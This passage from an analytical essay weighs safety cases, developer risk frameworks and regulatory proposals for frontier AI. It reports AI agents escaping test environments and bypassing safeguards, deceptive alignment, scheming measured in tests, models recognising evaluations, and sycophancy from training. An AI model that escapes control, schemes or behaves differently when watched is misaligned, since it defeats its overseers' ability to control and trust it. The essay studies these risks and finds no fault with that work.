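This argument was strong in 2024, when Clymer and colleagues wrote that AI systems seemed utterly incapable of causing such outcomes. They predicted that it would stop working for models that could automate half of all cognitive work. It is already weaker. AI agents have broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but a developer can no longer assume that a leading model lacks the skills to break into computers.

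Developers then have to rely more on the model's good behaviour, which is much harder to establish. Suppose a model does something dangerous in response to one request in 10 million. A million tests would have a 90% chance of finding no failure, while a billion requests in use would produce about 100 failures. A model might also behave well only because it is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out would probably require fundamental research advances.

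They define a catastrophe as, for instance, thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of one while a system is in use. They recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes, but 0.1% seems high even for the milder catastrophes. If ten companies each released four models a year and each model just met the threshold, the chance of at least one catastrophe from a year's releases would be about 4%, assuming the risks were independent. A threshold for each release is therefore of little use without a limit on the total risk from all releases.

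### Bringing established practice to frontier models

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues argue that work like this uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the practice behind it. Besides objecting to the focus on finished models, they cite a published template that bases the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on test evidence. The template gives no argument for why the evidence supports the claim, which is a serious omission when the claim is as absolute as "no risk".

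Their own proposal follows the usual order of safety engineering. A developer eliminates a hazard if possible and otherwise makes it less likely or less severe. The developer then documents the remaining risk, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Hazard logs record which hazards are unresolved and who has to act on them.

They sketch how this might work for a model that knows too much about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model learned from an enormous amount of text, so the developer cannot remove all of that knowledge. Training the model on human judgements of its answers makes it refuse more dangerous requests, but users can still get around the refusals. Further training, in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers, reduces the remaining risk. Training on human judgements can also make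 the model more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, and the risk owner has to accept that side effect too.

The top claim of the full argument is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". One branch covers weapons and another covers deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Each branch has separate arguments about development, release and later use, which makes it easier to see whether the developers acted early enough. But ALARP can support only the claim that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and the top claim is much stronger. A developer who followed this structure would still have to replace the top claim with one about an acceptable level of risk, and nobody has agreed on that level.

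The evidence is also hard to convert into an estimate of risk. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that reduced a measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the remainder could form part of the residual risk a developer accepts. The reduction is encouraging, but it was measured in test scenarios, and nobody knows how much it changes the chance of a catastrophe. Test results are also weaker evidence when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

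Feakins and colleagues are less convincing in some of their criticisms of Clymer and colleagues, who recommended that regulators read each safety case alongside a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. That history doesn't show that paying a second team to argue the other side is a mistake, and doing so directly counters confirmation bias.

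They also object to turning parts of a safety case into fixed standards, since the method is supposed to be flexible. Clymer and colleagues had in mind rules such as requiring a developer to secure a model's weights once the model can survive and copy itself on the internet. A rule like that cannot fit every case, but an inspector can check whether a company follows it, and a company under commercial pressure will find it harder to reinterpret than a long argument.

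### What the developers' frameworks accept

The largest AI companies have published frameworks for catastrophic risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", and called for risk governance to be proportional. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

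Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), combines a safety roadmap for the company, recommendations for the whole industry, and regular Risk Reports. It also sets out a process for external review of the Risk Reports.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also start from dangerous capabilities. So does the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table uses the 2025 versions of these three:

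| Framework | When the developer may go ahead | How safeguards grow with the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Safeguards keep catastrophic risk below an acceptable level | Each level of capability has its own safety and security standard |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | "High" capability requires them before release, "Critical" capability during development too |
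| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A review finds the safety case adequate | Reaching a "critical capability level" calls for stronger security and a safety case |
| EU code, July 2025 | Risks are acceptable under criteria the developer has set, with a safety margin | Scrutiny is proportionate to the risk |

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but sets no limit on its probability. The other frameworks also leave the developer to judge what is "acceptable" or "adequate". Car makers face the same problem with "unreasonable risk", but regulators have at least tied that phrase to the standard of a careful human driver.

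Starting from capability makes sense because developers can test whether a model can explain how to make a weapon long before they could estimate how many people would use it to make one. The draft British nuclear principles similarly allow the rigour of a safety demonstration to be based on the hazard when knowledge of the risk is poor. Capability thresholds are therefore a sensible way to decide how much scrutiny a model needs, but they do not establish how much remaining risk is acceptable.

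Feakins and colleagues compare these thresholds with safety integrity levels, which engineers use to specify how reliable a protective system must be. Suppose a dangerous event would happen once in ten years without protection, and the acceptable rate is once in 10,000 years. The protection must then reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. An AI developer who assigns a model to a safety level has neither rate, so a requirement for "stronger safeguards" cannot specify how many times better they must be. Integrity levels are also usually based on industry standards, whereas AI companies define their own safety levels.

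### Risk added to what competitors release

A company may argue that its model adds little risk because a competitor already offers one that is just as dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for this by letting OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

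Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 contained a looser version. It described some measures as recommendations for the industry, which the company's own adoption could depend on others following. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to be candid about a model's absolute risk even when its marginal risk, the risk it adds to existing risk, is small.

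The argument from marginal risk fits the gross disproportion test well. If one model refuses to give instructions that anyone can get from another within minutes, the refusal prevents very little harm, and the cost of an expensive safeguard might be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose two companies each release a model that could teach the same attack, and together the models create a 1% yearly chance that somebody carries it out. Each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing only its own model would change almost nothing, because attackers would use the other one. But withdrawing both would remove the 1% risk. If both companies rely on this argument, neither has to act, and each further release makes the argument more persuasive.

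Two other parts of the safety tradition count against this reasoning. Under GAMAB, a competitor's model is not a valid reference system just because it is on sale, since people may not have accepted its risk. A ceiling on total risk also applies regardless of who contributed to the risk, so a developer could add almost none and still contribute to an intolerable total. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor slows a race to the bottom but does not prevent one, because the general standard still falls if each company in turn settles just above the weakest. Reports that state both the absolute and the marginal risk are more useful to a regulator, who can act on all the companies at once.

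### The dispute of November 2026

In its report of 18 November 2026, the Commons committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee says that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, and that researchers and companies should only inform those decisions. This division of roles is close to Lowrance's distinction between measuring a risk and judging it.

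Several of the other gaps concern how to enforce a threshold. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee wants statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and a power to halt deployment. It also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so a regulator cannot later withdraw the model.

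A British threshold would have limited reach because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, so the committee also wants an international convention on AI safety. On 30 November its chair questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who called for "a new conversation about AI". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that Burnham quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute about companies that use AI to build their next models. The institute said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. A minister who set a numerical limit now would have no reliable way to tell whether a model met it.

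#### Westover's case against pacing by safety case

On the same day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a critique of one popular plan for slowing AI down. Under this plan, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development if they are not convinced. Westover makes two main objections.

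One objection to blocking dangerous releases is that it is too narrow and may come too late. Thieves could steal research from a company with poor security even if it never released anything dangerous. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. A promise to stop later is also less credible to other countries than stopping now. And if bad behaviour in a test can lead to a halt, companies have a reason to avoid tests that might reveal it.

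The second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. The auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects dangerous work to continue with the auditors' approval. The Nimrod's history makes this believable, since the airworthiness of one type of aircraft was a far better understood problem.

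Westover also has a lesser worry that the plan might pause AI for too long, which could let an adversary get ahead. This is in some tension with the fear that auditors will approve everything, although an unprincipled auditing system could make both mistakes.

Westover would instead begin with simple domestic limits, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research or capping the computing power they spend on that research. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security, researchers would develop a science of risk assessment, and governments would seek an international ban until people know how to build powerful AI safely. If that failed, Westover would have the United States sabotage China's progress to gain more time. Sabotage has grave dangers of its own and would need at least as much justification as a model release.

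The simple limits are easier to check, because an inspector can confirm a model's age without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But a limit such as six months is no better justified than an acceptance threshold. Its supporters would have to defend it as a precaution, and it would stop harmless research along with dangerous research.

#### Long's objection and the defence of safety cases

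Long, a doctoral student among the safety researchers at York, makes a more fundamental criticism. Long doubts that anyone knows how to apply their methods to advanced AI, or whether they would work. Anyone who tries immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems, which Long identifies with those of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. One can add that safety engineers mostly deal with complicated machines that fail, whereas a capable model might work against its own safeguards.

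Feakins and colleagues, also at York, are more optimistic. They accept that many quantitative methods will work poorly for such uncertain systems. But they point out that safety engineers have long accepted qualitative arguments, and that the basic steps of finding hazards, reducing them and recording what remains do not depend on the technology. They would also maintain the safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. This partly answers Westover's first objection, because the case would begin before the model's release and cover training, internal use and security.

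It does not answer the second one. In principle, if nobody can make a compelling case, the burden of proof means the developer may not proceed, so the method gives the right answer and only the auditors can fail. But the standard is extremely demanding. A developer who was 99% sure that a model was safe would still leave a 1% risk, ten times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues used as an example. Whether auditors would stop a company worth hundreds of billions of pounds over that 1% depends on their legal powers and independence, which are among the things the Commons committee found missing.
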